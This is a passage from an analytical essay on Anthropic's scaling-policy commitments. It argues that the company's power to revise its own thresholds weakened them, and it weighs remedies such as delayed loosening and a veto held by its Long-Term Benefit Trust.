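Anthropic paused voluntarily, nine months after dropping the rule that would have required it to. Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly say that flexibility did not make the company reckless. But Anthropic chose the timing, length and conditions of the pause itself, while critics were protesting outside its offices and its shares had just gone on sale. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not think a six-week pause would be ruinous. They might have reacted differently to a year's delay, which is the kind of delay a binding commitment is meant to secure.

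### Ignorance, measurement or the power to revise

In 2023 Anthropic did not know when its models would reach the thresholds, whether it would be ahead of or behind its competitors by then, or what it would lose by stopping. It had a better idea of who would bear the loss, because it was writing a rule for itself. The policy therefore began as a bet that the safeguards would be ready in time and that others would follow. The bet succeeded at ASL-3 but not at the higher levels, where the safeguards were harder to develop and governments had not acted.

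Measurement went badly, but ambiguity alone did not defeat the policy. The evidence was just as unclear in May 2025, and Anthropic chose caution because it required little sacrifice. Doubt became a reason to rewrite the policy when caution might have meant stopping. Better tests would have helped, but they would not have reduced the sacrifice. Even if a perfect test had shown in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was over the threshold, Anthropic would still have faced rivals that were not bound, and it could still have changed the rule.

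The decisive weakness was therefore the power to revise. The commitment lasted while it was easy to keep, and the people it would have burdened could release themselves once it became hard. But if Anthropic is right that a lone pause lets the least careful developers set the pace, taking that power away from one company might have made things worse. The three-company example points to a rule that none of the companies can revise, which only governments can supply.

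Without a law, a company could apply the thresholds that people would have written years ago. Researchers in 2020, or Anthropic's staff in 2023, had strong opinions about which abilities would be alarming, but they did not know which company's model would have those abilities first or how much money that model would be making. If they would have called for a halt once a model doubled the speed of AI research, that judgment deserves some weight now. People tend to move a threshold as they approach it, and asking what they would have said earlier is a way to notice this.

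Anyone who tries today to work out what those people would have written knows the consequences of the answer. It is safer to use what they actually wrote, but some of that was mistaken. Several early tests of biological knowledge showed much less than their designers had hoped, and a company that stopped whenever a model passed them would have stopped for a poor reason. The people who wrote the old thresholds had less bias but also less information, which is the usual trade-off with a veil of ignorance.

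Delaying when looser thresholds take effect would let Anthropic use more of what it learns. It could revise a threshold at any time, but a looser version would apply only to models whose training began at least a year later. Anthropic could then correct a bad test without loosening the threshold for the model it was about to release. To abuse this rule, it would have to predict its position a year ahead, which is difficult when the leading AI companies are a few months apart. It could still cancel the delay unless someone else had to agree.

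Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate to hold a veto over any loosening of a threshold. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they can elect and remove a majority of its directors. This guards against conflicts of interest, but it doesn't hide from the trustees whom a decision will affect. With the trust holding a veto, the people who stood to lose money from a pause could no longer cancel it by themselves, though the problem of rivals who have promised nothing would remain.
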